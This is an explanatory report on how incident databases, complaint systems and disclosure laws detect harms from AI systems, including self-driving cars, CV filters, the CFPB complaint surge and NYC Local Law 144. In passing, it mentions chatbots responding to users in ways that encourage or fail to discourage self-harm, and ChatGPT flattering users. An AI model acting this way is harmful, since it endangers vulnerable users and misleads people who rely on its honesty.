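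California offers an unusual chance to check a database against fuller records. Companies that test self-driving cars there must report every collision to the state within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those collision reports with AIID entries from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID recorded zero to four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for slow reporting, raised the correlation to at most 0.20.

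The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", first using the AIID entries and then using the state's reports. The two classifications agreed in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. Part of the mismatch may arise because the AIID also includes incidents outside California and Teslas under human supervision. Still, car crashes happen in public and leave damage behind, so if news-based entries track them this poorly, there is little reason to expect them to track wrongful rejections.

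The mileage reports make it possible to calculate incidents per mile, which a count of entries alone does not. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of AIID incidents stayed roughly flat while the cars drove many more miles. Incidents per mile appeared to fall, but the decline was small enough to be due to chance.

### Estimating exposure and harm separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to use the databases without treating raw incident counts as measures of risk. The analyst first writes a monitoring question that specifies four things: who or what is at risk, which of them were exposed to that risk, what event counts as harm, and over what period. For self-driving cars, the question is how many incidents involving injury or property damage highly automated vehicles have each calendar year, relative to the miles they drive on US public roads. To write the question,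 the analyst must decide whether, for instance, a car with a human supervisor counts.

The next step is to estimate harm and exposure separately, for two successive periods. The best evidence comes from an existing reporting system that gives the figure directly. Without one, the analyst combines indirect sources to set a lower and an upper limit. For harm, database entries can serve as the lower limit and a broader category, such as all motor vehicle accidents, as the upper one. Exposure has no ready-made lower limit, so the analyst must build both limits from other data. If there are no usable figures, experts can suggest a range.

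If the plausible range is wider than a factor of 100, the analyst abstains, which counts as a finding. The analyst also abstains if an automated database search finds fewer than three matching incidents in either period. Otherwise, the analyst compares the two trends and puts the harm in one of four categories.

| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
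| **Exposure falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

Trends in harm are easier to estimate from an incident database than totals, provided the database records a steady share of harms. If it records 1 per cent of harms in each of two years and the entries double, harm has doubled too. This method fails if the share changes, for example because one case goes viral, and it doesn't work for kinds of harm that never enter the database.

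Self-driving cars are a favourable case because US regulators require crash reports. In the revised version of the paper, reported incidents rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while estimated mileage rose from about 57 million to 187 million. Incidents per million miles therefore fell from roughly 9.4 to 5.4, so the classification is "mitigating", even though the number of incidents nearly doubled. Even here, the mileage estimate was less reliable than the incident count. The April 2026 version had treated an industry association's running totals as annual mileage, which made it appear that mileage had only doubled.

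The self-harm study shows how much can depend on such choices. It estimated how many people in the US who use conversational AI for emotional support receive responses that encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fail to discourage them. For the April version, the researchers found two matching AIID incidents in 2024 and 17 in 2025. Two was too few, so they turned to the AIM, which had eight and 55. The estimated number of people harmed rose from between 9 and 17 to between 100,000 and 1 million, while estimated exposure rose from 64 million to 88 million people, and they classified the harm as "escalating". In the revised version, harm grew by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by a factor of about three, which changes the classification to "mitigating".

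The rise from a dozen or so people to at least 100,000 in one year probably came more from new information than from changes in what chatbots did. In October 2025 OpenAI disclosed that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, more than 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. That figure covers all such conversations, not only those in which the chatbot replied badly, but OpenAI could at least search what users had written. The operator of a CV filter can't find wrongful rejections this way, because applicants don't write to the filter about them.

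Wrongful arrests after a mistaken facial recognition match are closer to the harms of an embedded model, because the software works behind a police decision. The people arrested do know that something has happened to them, but Mengesha and colleagues still could not classify these cases. The American Civil Liberties Union documented two a year from 2022 to 2024. Seven federal agencies ran about 60,000 searches over several years, but nobody keeps a full inventory of searches by state and local police, who do most of them.

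For the CV filter, an outsider would need to estimate how many qualified applicants it wrongly rejects each year. A database might contain one such case, and the only certain upper limit is the filter's 80,000 rejections. That range is far wider than a factor of 100, so the outsider would have to abstain. The employer's records show how many applications the filter screened, but nobody records how many rejections were wrong. Mengesha and colleagues warn that people could use "unclassifiable" as an excuse to do nothing, when it may only mean that nobody has the data.

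### What the entries show about companies

Incident databases may be useful for studying what happens after someone exposes a harm, even if they are poor at measuring harm. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) argue this in *From Incidents to Insights*, based on 962 AIID incidents. Besides users, their categories of people harmed include "participants", who encounter an AI system while doing something else, such as applying for a job, and members of the public, who encounter one in ordinary civic life, such as when applying to a government office or visiting a hospital. The database therefore includes affected people who never chose to use AI, but only in cases that became public.

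Only 48 of the incidents had a recorded official response from a developer or operator. When the developer and operator were both known and were large technology companies, there were often few formal responses or none. There was tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI got more substantial replies than individual users did, such as a formal investigation rather than a blog post. If so, going public may help organisations such as the Turkish media outlets more than individuals such as the electrician.

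Popchanovska and colleagues found far more responses in news coverage. They examined one article for each of 9,705 entries from all three databases and classified the responses reported in 6,893. More than three-quarters of these 6,893 entries included at least one legal, restrictive or financial measure, or a denial. The two results are compatible because Richards and colleagues counted only official acknowledgements from the organisations responsible, while this study also counted lawsuits, regulators' actions and promises that nobody had checked. An entry often means that a dispute is already under way, so this evidence will also miss embedded failures that nobody disputes.

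Company filings are a possible alternative to news reports. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents for which the responsible company had filed reports both before and after the incident, and checked whether those reports mentioned that type of risk. For half of the incidents, neither the earlier nor the later reports mentioned it. The filings mentioned the type of risk behind 67 per cent of system failures, such as false information or security flaws, but only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as disinformation or damage to the information ecosystem. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had disclosed the type of risk behind Gemini's message to the student, but not the type behind the Turkish outlets' loss of traffic.

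The companies had reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7 per cent. All of the incidents were already public, so lack of awareness is unlikely to be the main reason most went unreported. Companies write filings for investors, and one failure may be too small to matter to a very large company. The share of incidents whose risk type was missing from filings fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. But this measure is loose, because a general warning about inaccurate AI counts as covering a particular inaccurate output.

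Companies that only operated a system had warned of the relevant type of risk before 24 per cent of their incidents, compared with 58 per cent for companies that had developed the system. This difference matters for embedded models because the employer, bank or benefits office that uses one has often bought it from somebody else. Many such organisations are not covered, since 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents involved no company registered with the Commission.

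### Will news coverage keep up?

News coverage may become a worse guide to AI failures as AI becomes ordinary, because journalists may not report the fiftieth wrongful arrest or invented legal citation as they did the first. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) raise this concern in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by researchers and insurers. They note that growing public interest in AI increases the number of database entries while familiarity reduces it. They suspect that the loss of coverage "heavily dominates", but they did not measure either effect.

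The uncertainty affects how to read their own results. They compared AIID entries on generative and other advanced AI with business spending on access to the leading models. Between 2023 and 2025, entries roughly doubled while spending grew 25-fold, so entries per dollar fell to 8.7 per cent of their earlier level. Across a wider set of measures, incidents relative to use fell by more than 80 per cent, which they take as a sign that the technology is becoming more reliable.

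A fall in coverage alone could also produce the 8.7 per cent, if the share of failures reaching the AIID had dropped to less than a tenth of what it was. That drop is large enough that improving models probably explain some of the change, but no one can say how much without an independent count of failures. The comparison also reveals little about older embedded systems. Its count of lawsuits, for example, leaves out cases about hiring algorithms and credit-scoring tools unless they involve generative AI.

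### Can the law make companies report?

Several governments now have laws requiring some AI companies to report serious failures, much as aviation regulators collect reports of near misses instead of relying on news coverage. The table summarizes three of these laws, based largely on Mengesha and colleagues' descriptions.

| Law | Who must report | What counts | Is publication required? |
|---|---|---|---|
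| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, operators | Serious incidents, including harm to people, rights, property or the environment | No |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | No |

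SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act was originally due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

The two American laws cover few of the systems discussed here, because they concern advanced general-purpose models and catastrophic harms, not CV filters that wrongly reject applicants. The EU law is much more relevant, because its high-risk category includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Mengesha and colleagues object that its definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious, and that reports go to different authorities with no duty to combine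 or publish them. Researchers may therefore see little of what companies report.

A duty to report can help when a company knows about a failure but would rather keep quiet. Companies volunteered few of the incidents that were already public, so reporting could improve a lot. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research which found that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. But mine operators know when a miner has been hurt, so the result may not carry over to AI failures that companies don't know about.

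The CV filter's operator does not know which applicants it has wrongly rejected. Article 73 generally requires a serious incident to be reported within 15 days of the developer or, where applicable, the operator becoming aware of it, so no deadline applies to a failure that neither has noticed. In the invented example, an employer that reported every failure it knew of would report about one of its 2,000 wrongful rejections a year, and the authority might reasonably decide that a single missed interview was not serious. Discrimination would count as a breach of rights, but the employer may never have calculated the pass rates needed to detect it.

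Such a duty could even discourage a company from looking for errors. An employer that checks its rejections may have to report the errors it finds, but if it doesn't check, it can truthfully say that it knows of none. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring developers to run a post-market monitoring system. How much that helps will depend on whether the monitoring includes the people the system rejected, which may require a software supplier to get records from its customers.

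A legal duty cannot supply facts that no longer exist, either. Paeth and colleagues point out that a company may not have kept adequate logs, someone may have destroyed them, and customers may have altered the system since. To show that an AI system caused a harm, an investigator also has to work out what would have happened without it. If a recruiter made the final choice from a list the system had ranked, that may be impossible to work out for any one applicant.

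California's rule for self-driving cars avoids much of this difficulty. Companies must report collisions, whether or not their software was to blame, and the number of miles driven. A similar rule for hiring would require employers to report how many applicants a filter screened and how many it rejected from each group, even if nobody had identified a rejection as a mistake. These reports would supply the exposure figure that the databases lack and reveal large gaps between groups. Someone would still have to examine a sample of the rejected applications to estimate how many were wrongly rejected.

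## What can be learned from the few complaints that arrive?

The mix of people who complain may show which groups a system fails most, even though the number of complaints is a poor guide to how often it fails. If women make up 20 per cent of a bank's loan applicants but 40 per cent of those who complain about a refusal, the bank may be treating them worse. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a statistical test for a database of reports about one particular system. The people reporting do not need to know how the system treated anyone else, because whoever runs the database makes that comparison.

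### From over-representation to harm

The administrator of the database first lists the groups to check, which may overlap (women, people over 65, women over 65), and finds out what share of the affected population each group makes up. The administrator also chooses a factor, β, for how much over-representation matters. The test raises an alarm once there is strong evidence that, for some group,

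share of reports > β × share of affected population

With β = 1.75, the alarm for women at the bank concerns a share of reports above 35 per cent.

Women might also be over-represented because they complain more readily, or because more of their complaints are mistaken. To allow for this, Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio, ρ, as the probability that a person reports divided by the probability that the system harms them. Unlike the reporting rate, ρ includes reports from people who suffered no harm. If a system harms 100 people and the database receives 20 reports, ρ is 0.2, even if five of the 20 are mistaken.

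Each group G has its own ratio, ρ_G. By Bayes' rule, a group's over-representation equals its members' probability of reporting divided by the average probability:

share of reports ÷ share of population = P(report | G) ÷ P(report)

A probability of reporting is the report-to-incidence ratio multiplied by the probability of harm. Substituting this above and below the line gives

over-representation = (ρ_G ÷ ρ) × relative risk

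where relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the rate for everyone. Now suppose that the group's ratio is at most b times the average, so that ρ_G ÷ ρ ≤ b. If the group is over-represented by at least β, then

relative risk ≥ β ÷ b

In the paper's example, β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, which means that no group submits over 25 per cent more reports per harm than average. A group that triggers the alarm then has a relative risk of at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4, so the system harms its members at least 40 per cent more often than average. This figure depends on b, which the administrator cannot work out from the reports.

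With stronger assumptions, the same alarm can put a lower limit on a group's actual rate of harm. Suppose the group's unharmed members report as often as the average person, and its harmed members twice as often. If the group as a whole reports at least 1.5 times as often as average, at least half its members must have suffered harm.

### Why the administrator can check after every report

Repeating a significance test every time new data arrive is normally a mistake, because each repeat could produce a striking result by chance, and enough repeats probably will. Dai and colleagues use tests designed for continuous checking. The one that performed best overall works like a series of bets.

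A gambler starts with £1 and, before each complaint about the bank, bets that it will come from a woman. If it does, the gambler's money grows by 32.5 per cent. If not, it shrinks by 17.5 per cent. When women submit exactly 35 per cent of complaints, these bets are fair, because 0.35 × 1.325 + 0.65 × 0.825 = 1. When women submit fewer, the gambler loses on average. In either case, by Ville's inequality, the probability that the £1 ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. The administrator can therefore check the gambler's money after every complaint and treat a large sum as evidence that women's share is above 35 per cent.

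Checking more groups creates more opportunities for a false alarm, so the required fortune rises with the number of groups. For 29 groups and a 10 per cent overall risk of a false alarm, it is £290. If women submitted half of the reports, the gambler's money would typically grow by about 4.5 per cent per report and reach £290 after roughly 130 reports. The real method also adjusts the bet size as reports arrive, to reach an alarm sooner.

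### Vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues tried the test on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which takes voluntary reports from patients and mandatory ones from health professionals and manufacturers. The researchers divided vaccinated people into 29 groups by age and sex, set β at 2 and replayed the reports in the order they arrived.

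The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men faced the greatest risk, so the test could have identified the pattern earlier and with less data. The researchers had some benefit of hindsight because they already knew to look at myocarditis, but they suggest that early case reports could have alerted an administrator to it.

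For mortgages they had to simulate the reports. They used 2019 data on about 183,000 applicants to three of the largest US lenders, and counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. That is a reasonable proxy, though a lender can have other grounds for refusing such a person. There were 115 groups, defined by race, sex and age.

The researchers then invented three patterns of reporting. In the first, 90 per cent of refused applicants with healthy finances reported their refusal, compared with 10 per cent of those with the worst finances. In the second, everyone who was refused a loan reported it. The third reversed the first, so most reports came from people with weaker finances. The table gives the betting test's average results over 100 random orderings of the reports.

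| Who reports most | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of flagged group | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Refused applicants with weak finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The test found groups that did fare worse, even when most reports came from people who did not meet the definition of harm. This result is encouraging for detecting failures of hidden AI, because applicants would only have to report that the lender had turned them down, without having to recognise a mistake.

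However, the guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. In the third pattern, one group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.7 times the average. An administrator who allowed for that could conclude from an alarm at β = 1.8 only that the relative risk was at least 1.8 ÷ 2.7, or 0.67, which does not establish above-average harm. The test flagged badly affected groups because of the characteristics of this particular data set, and it might do worse on another. In one case, with β at 1.6 and reports mostly from people with weak finances, the groups that a faster, approximate version of the test flagged first had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

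The simulations also assumed far more reporting than a hidden system is likely to attract. A low reporting rate makes the wait for an alarm much longer, though it does not bias the test if it is equally low for every group. The hypothetical CV filter described earlier would draw about five complaints a year, so even 403 reports would take about 80 years to arrive.

### When the harmed group stays quiet

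Unequal reporting is a more serious problem than slow reporting. Suppose a system harms one group twice as often as average, but the group submits half as many reports per harm. Its over-representation is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the same as for a group with average rates of harm and reporting. The table shows how different combinations of these rates look to an administrator who has set β at 1.75.

| Relative risk | Group's report-to-incidence ratio, relative to average | Over-representation | Alarm? |
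|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Yes, given enough reports |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | Yes, though the harm is only average |

More reports would not help in the second or third row, because they would only make the administrator more certain that the group was not over-represented. The factor b limits how much a group may over-report but sets no minimum, so a well-chosen b can justify trusting an alarm but cannot justify treating the absence of an alarm as a sign that the group is unharmed.

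The third row describes people who do not know that the system exists, and may also describe people who know about it but have never heard of the reporting database. As with drug side effects, the people who go undetected may often be those with the least education. A system that fails every group equally will not trigger an alarm either, however often it fails.

Outsiders also need to know who was affected. US law makes lenders disclose data on mortgage applicants, so Dai and colleagues could calculate each group's share. Outsiders usually have no such figures for people whose job applications went through a particular filter.

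### Estimating reporting rates from repeated reports

If an administrator could measure how readily each group reports problems, they could correct for the over-representation of groups that report more. One way to measure this is to look at how often different people report the same event. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses this method on New York City residents' requests for city services, such as dealing with a damaged tree.

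A neighbourhood that submits few reports about damaged trees may have few damaged trees, or its residents may seldom report them. The first report about a tree establishes that the problem exists, so the speed at which further reports about it arrive indicates how readily residents report problems. This method doesn't require counting the trees that nobody reported.

Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 reported trees, and each tree remains a problem for ten days after its first report. In that time, other residents of the first neighbourhood submit 200 more reports about these trees, or 0.2 per tree per day. In the second they submit 50, or 0.05 per tree per day. If reports arrive at random at these rates, the probability that a damaged tree goes ten days without any report is e^(−2), about 14 per cent, in the first neighbourhood and e^(−0.5), about 61 per cent, in the second. The second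 neighbourhood therefore probably has many more damaged trees than the first, even though both have the same number of reported trees.

The method assumes that one report does not make another more or less likely. A resident who keeps calling until somebody comes would violate that assumption, so the researchers removed repeat reports with matching phone numbers, email addresses or full names. They also had to leave out requests that the city never inspected, so their estimates may apply only to the kinds of problems that get inspected.

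The method fails at its first step when a hidden model wrongly rejects an applicant. Many people can walk past the same damaged tree, but only one applicant receives a given rejection, so there is no second witness whose report could be used to estimate how likely the first one was. A fault that rejected hundreds of applicants for the same reason could be treated as one event with hundreds of witnesses, but the administrator would first have to know that the rejections had a common cause. City inspectors can also go and look at the tree, whereas the evidence of a wrongful rejection is in the employer's files.

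### Estimating the total from overlapping lists

Ecologists use capture–recapture to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later check what fraction of a second catch is marked. To use the method on people, it is only necessary that the same person could appear on two separate lists.

Suppose a helpline knows of 60 people whom an automated system has wrongly refused a benefit, and a legal aid office knows of 40, with 12 people on both lists. The helpline has therefore heard from 12 of the legal aid office's 40 cases, or 30 per cent. If it has heard from 30 per cent of all cases, its 60 cases imply a total of

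60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200

The two lists contain 88 different people, so about 112 others appear on neither. The estimated reporting rate is 30 per cent for the helpline and 20 per cent for the legal aid office. With enough cases, an analyst could repeat the calculation for each group and compare the rates.

This works only if being on one list does not change a person's chance of being on the other. If the helpline refers callers to the legal aid office, the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too small. The two organisations must also recognise when they have recorded the same person, and the population must stay much the same while they compile their lists. Most importantly for hidden AI, everyone harmed must have had some chance of appearing on each list, ideally an equal chance.

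If the system in the example had harmed 2,000 people but only 200 of them knew that something had gone wrong, the other 1,800 would never call the helpline or visit the office. The lists could contain the same names as in the example, and the estimate would still be 200, missing nine-tenths of the people harmed. Adding a third organisation that waits for people to come forward would not fix this.

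One of the lists therefore has to come from somewhere other than complaints. If an auditor examined a random sample of refusals and found 50 that were wrong, and five of the people wrongly refused had complained, the estimated reporting rate would be 10 per cent. The independent counts of drug side effects described earlier serve the same purpose. With a hidden system, only someone with access to the refused cases can make such a count, and the count already gives them a direct estimate of the error rate, so they need the complaints much less.

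### Collecting reports on purpose

Even an imperfect collection of reports about one system would be better than scattered posts and emails. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, which shares several authors with the paper on the test, describes a general design in which people affected by a particular system report their experiences, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action agreed in advance. For example, a finding of bias might lead to a legal case, or a sudden rise in dangerous answers might lead a company to withdraw an update. According to the paper's June 2026 version, no public scheme of this kind for AI is in mainstream use.

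Who runs the scheme affects what it can achieve. A developer can look up more data and repair the system, but may ignore or hide what it finds. An outside organisation can apply pressure through the press or the courts, but has little information beyond the reports and often depends on temporary funding. UberCheats, a browser extension that outsiders built to check drivers' pay, no longer exists. An organisation that uses somebody else's system, such as a hospital, is in between. In one hospital system, clinicians' feedback on software that writes up medical appointments revealed errors that might affect patient safety, but those clinicians could read what the software wrote.

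Combining individual experiences can turn a suspicion into evidence. FairFare pools information about what ride-hailing drivers earn, which helped them organise and contributed to legislation. Mozilla's RegretsReporter collected YouTube videos that people wished they had not watched. It found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos and that the problem was worse for people who did not speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm because of the study. In both cases, people already suspected a problem with a system they used regularly.

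Social media can supply reports without a dedicated reporting form. Researchers who analysed the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT found that posts about using the chatbot for therapy, companionship or emotional support increased substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and that they could have spotted the change almost as it happened. But they could not say how common such use was or what had caused the increase. People are also more likely to post about failures that make a good story, such as ChatGPT's flattery, which was funny, alarming and easy to show in a screenshot, than about an automated rejection letter.

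A reporting form exists for less visible systems. The German campaign group AlgorithmWatch announced in *Algorithmic discrimination* (19 May 2025) that it had opened an online form for reporting suspected discrimination by automated systems. It promised to investigate reports and to confront politicians and the companies involved with the evidence. People can report anonymously and attach letters, screenshots or recordings.

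In the instructions in *Report algorithmic discrimination!*, AlgorithmWatch acknowledges that such discrimination is hard to notice and explains that it often becomes evident when two people compare their experiences of the same system. The sample report comes from someone whose insurance quote was higher than an acquaintance's. People cannot make this kind of comparison for some effects. For example, if software sends more police patrols to a neighbourhood, residents may see the patrols but cannot tell that software is the reason.

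AlgorithmWatch does not appear to have published any findings from the form so far. Even a large number of reports might not suit the test Dai and colleagues devised, because the form accepts reports about any system. A hundred reports spread over 80 employers, insurers and public offices would include too few about any one of them. A single well-documented report may still be enough for a journalist or researcher to start an investigation, whatever the reporting rate.

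### When complaints become cheap

AI also makes it easier to complain, which changes the reporting rate. The effect may already be visible in complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator that forwards them to financial companies for a response. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) gives these totals.

| Year | Complaints received |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 |
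| 2021 | 994,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 |

About 5.8 million of the complaints in 2025 concerned credit or consumer reports. The bureau links the increase to large language models and AI agents, which it believes help "bad actors" flood the system with duplicate and baseless complaints. It argues that this makes it harder to deal with real grievances and to use complaints to monitor risks in financial markets.

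AI probably explains part of the increase, but the bureau does not estimate how much. Complaints nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* reported that in June 2026 the bureau blamed several overlapping causes, including credit repair firms that use the complaint process as a business tool and social media influencers who encourage followers to complain. American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* pointed to a scam that spread on TikTok in 2025.

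It is also unclear how many of the complaints are baseless. Of the 6 million sent to companies in 2025, companies returned about 470,000, or 8 per cent, on suspicion of fraud, and a single credit reporting agency accounted for more than nine-tenths of those. Companies closed 40 per cent of complaints about credit reports with non-monetary relief, such as correcting inaccurate data. They may sometimes grant relief just to avoid trouble, but the figure makes it seem unlikely that nearly all the growth in complaints is spurious.

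A complaint written with AI can still be true. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) cites work by Sang and Bae showing that consumers increasingly draft complaints with ChatGPT. Some of them may have a sound case but struggle to write a formal letter. For these people, AI removes an obstacle that kept real failures out of the records.

The same thing seems to be happening elsewhere. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists 84 surges in demand for government services that officials or other credible sources had attributed to AI. Ten were surges in complaints to regulators. In 87 per cent of the cases, people used language models to produce text with little effort. The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the surges, and some began before ChatGPT's release.

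As with entries in an incident database, more complaints need not mean more failures. If the failure rate halves while the reporting rate quadruples, and exposure stays the same, complaints double even though the system has improved. Interpreting such a trend requires measuring the reporting rate independently in both periods.

AI complaint tools can also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose a group makes up 20 per cent of the affected population, is harmed at the average rate and submits 20 per cent of reports. If its members adopt a tool that doubles their reports while everyone else's stay the same, their share rises to a third. They are now over-represented by a factor of about 1.67, enough for an eventual alarm at β = 1.6, although the system's treatment of them has not changed. An administrator who had chosen b = 1.25 from older data would wrongly conclude that they faced extra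 harm.

A state can be over-represented in complaints for different reasons. Georgia had about 3.2 per cent of the US population in the 2020 census but 7.8 per cent of all CFPB complaints in 2025, about 2.4 times its share of the population. Financial companies may make more mistakes about people in Georgia, or credit repair firms may be busier there, and the complaint totals fit either explanation.

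Better reporting pages and chatbots that draft complaints do little for people who do not suspect that anything went wrong. Complaints about visible problems may therefore grow much faster than those about hidden ones, making the few useful reports of hidden failures harder to find.

Regulators can further distort what complaints show when they try to reduce the number they receive. On 4 February 2026 the CFPB began showing people warnings, and requiring them to agree to statements, before they could complain about any financial product, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*. If complaints fall after that date, the warnings may be the reason, rather than better service. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had added obstacles in 14 of their 84 cases. They warn that obstacles such as fees and in-person appointments disproportionately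 deter people who are poorer or less comfortable with technology.

Researchers will also find it harder to work out what has changed, because the CFPB announced in August 2026 that it would stop publishing people's written accounts of their complaints, which it considered one-sided (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) searched 687,241 of these accounts, written between January 2022 and August 2024, for text produced with AI. The records included postcodes, so the study could compare areas by education and by how urban they were. Such comparisons could help show whose reporting rate had risen.

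## Does telling people about the AI bring complaints back?

Telling people about an AI system has not yet brought in many complaints, but the main attempt, in New York City, was a poor test. Since July 2023 the city has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers to tell job applicants when software helps screen them. Few of the employers that researchers checked had posted such a notice, and most test calls to the city's complaint line were misrouted. Even applicants who read a notice would not learn from it whether the software had made a mistake. Laws that give people the reasons for a decision, or the record behind it, look more useful. The EU's main new duty to tell people about high-risk AI does not start until December 2027.

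### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods and substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement in hiring or promotion. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an independent auditor must have checked the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. Ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that the tool will assess them and which qualifications or characteristics it will look at.

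The audit compares groups by their impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the tool selects divided by the highest share it selects from any group. The hiring filter in an earlier example passed 30 of every 100 qualified applicants under forty and 20 of every 100 over forty. If those were its overall pass rates, the older group's impact ratio would be 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. A rule of thumb in US employment law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 requires ratios only for sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these, so its audit would not reveal this difference between age groups. The audit also does not check whether individual rejections were right, and a filter that rejected good applicants at random from every group would have ratios close to 1.

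This law lets an employer keep using a tool that does badly in the audit, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. The law also does not cover software that searches a bank of CVs or picks people to invite to apply. Those people have not applied for a specific job, so they receive neither a notice nor a rejection.

Employers can meet the notice duty by posting a general statement in the jobs section of their website, without naming a particular position. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to opt out by requesting a different selection process, but an employer need not provide a different process unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability. An applicant may therefore be able to avoid the software only by not applying.

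Enforcement relies on complaints, and the complaint procedure is poorly suited to wrongful rejections. DCWP asks people for the tool's name and type, but employers don't have to include the name in the notice. People can report a missing audit or notice, while claims of discrimination go to a different agency. An applicant has nothing to report under this law if a properly audited and disclosed filter wrongly rejects her. If the employer never told her about the filter, she has a valid complaint but probably doesn't know it.

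### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Four months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Acting as job seekers, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

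The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have used it but decided that the law did not apply. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

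The researchers call it "null compliance" when an outsider finds no notice and can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or exempt from it. An applicant can't tell either, so she can't assume from a missing notice that a person read her CV.

The study mostly covered employers that hire Cornell University graduates, and because the students did not submit applications, they could not see notices emailed to applicants. But even documents on websites were hard to find. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit report, and often found nothing within the 30 minutes. Of the documents they thought might be audit reports, only 31 per cent were.

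The published audits were also suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet people in the auditing industry told researchers in a companion study that many, if not most, of these tools fall below that level. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, but employers have a clear incentive to hide them. Fines under Local Law 144 range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, while a published audit that suggests discrimination could be evidence in a much larger lawsuit.

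### Why so few complaints arrived

Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints to DCWP under the law when they published their study. The New York State Comptroller then audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department still received extremely few complaints and had not tried to find out why.

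The complaint line partly explains why DCWP received few complaints. The Comptroller's staff phoned 311, the city's general information number, with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. The city's records did not list most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools, and the online instructions did not explain how to submit one.

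But bad routing cannot be the whole explanation. If real callers had the same experience, about one in four complaints arrived. The number received was so low that four times as many would probably still be few for a city with millions of workers. Most of the missing complaints must never have been made, because applicants did not know about the software, the law or any mistake.

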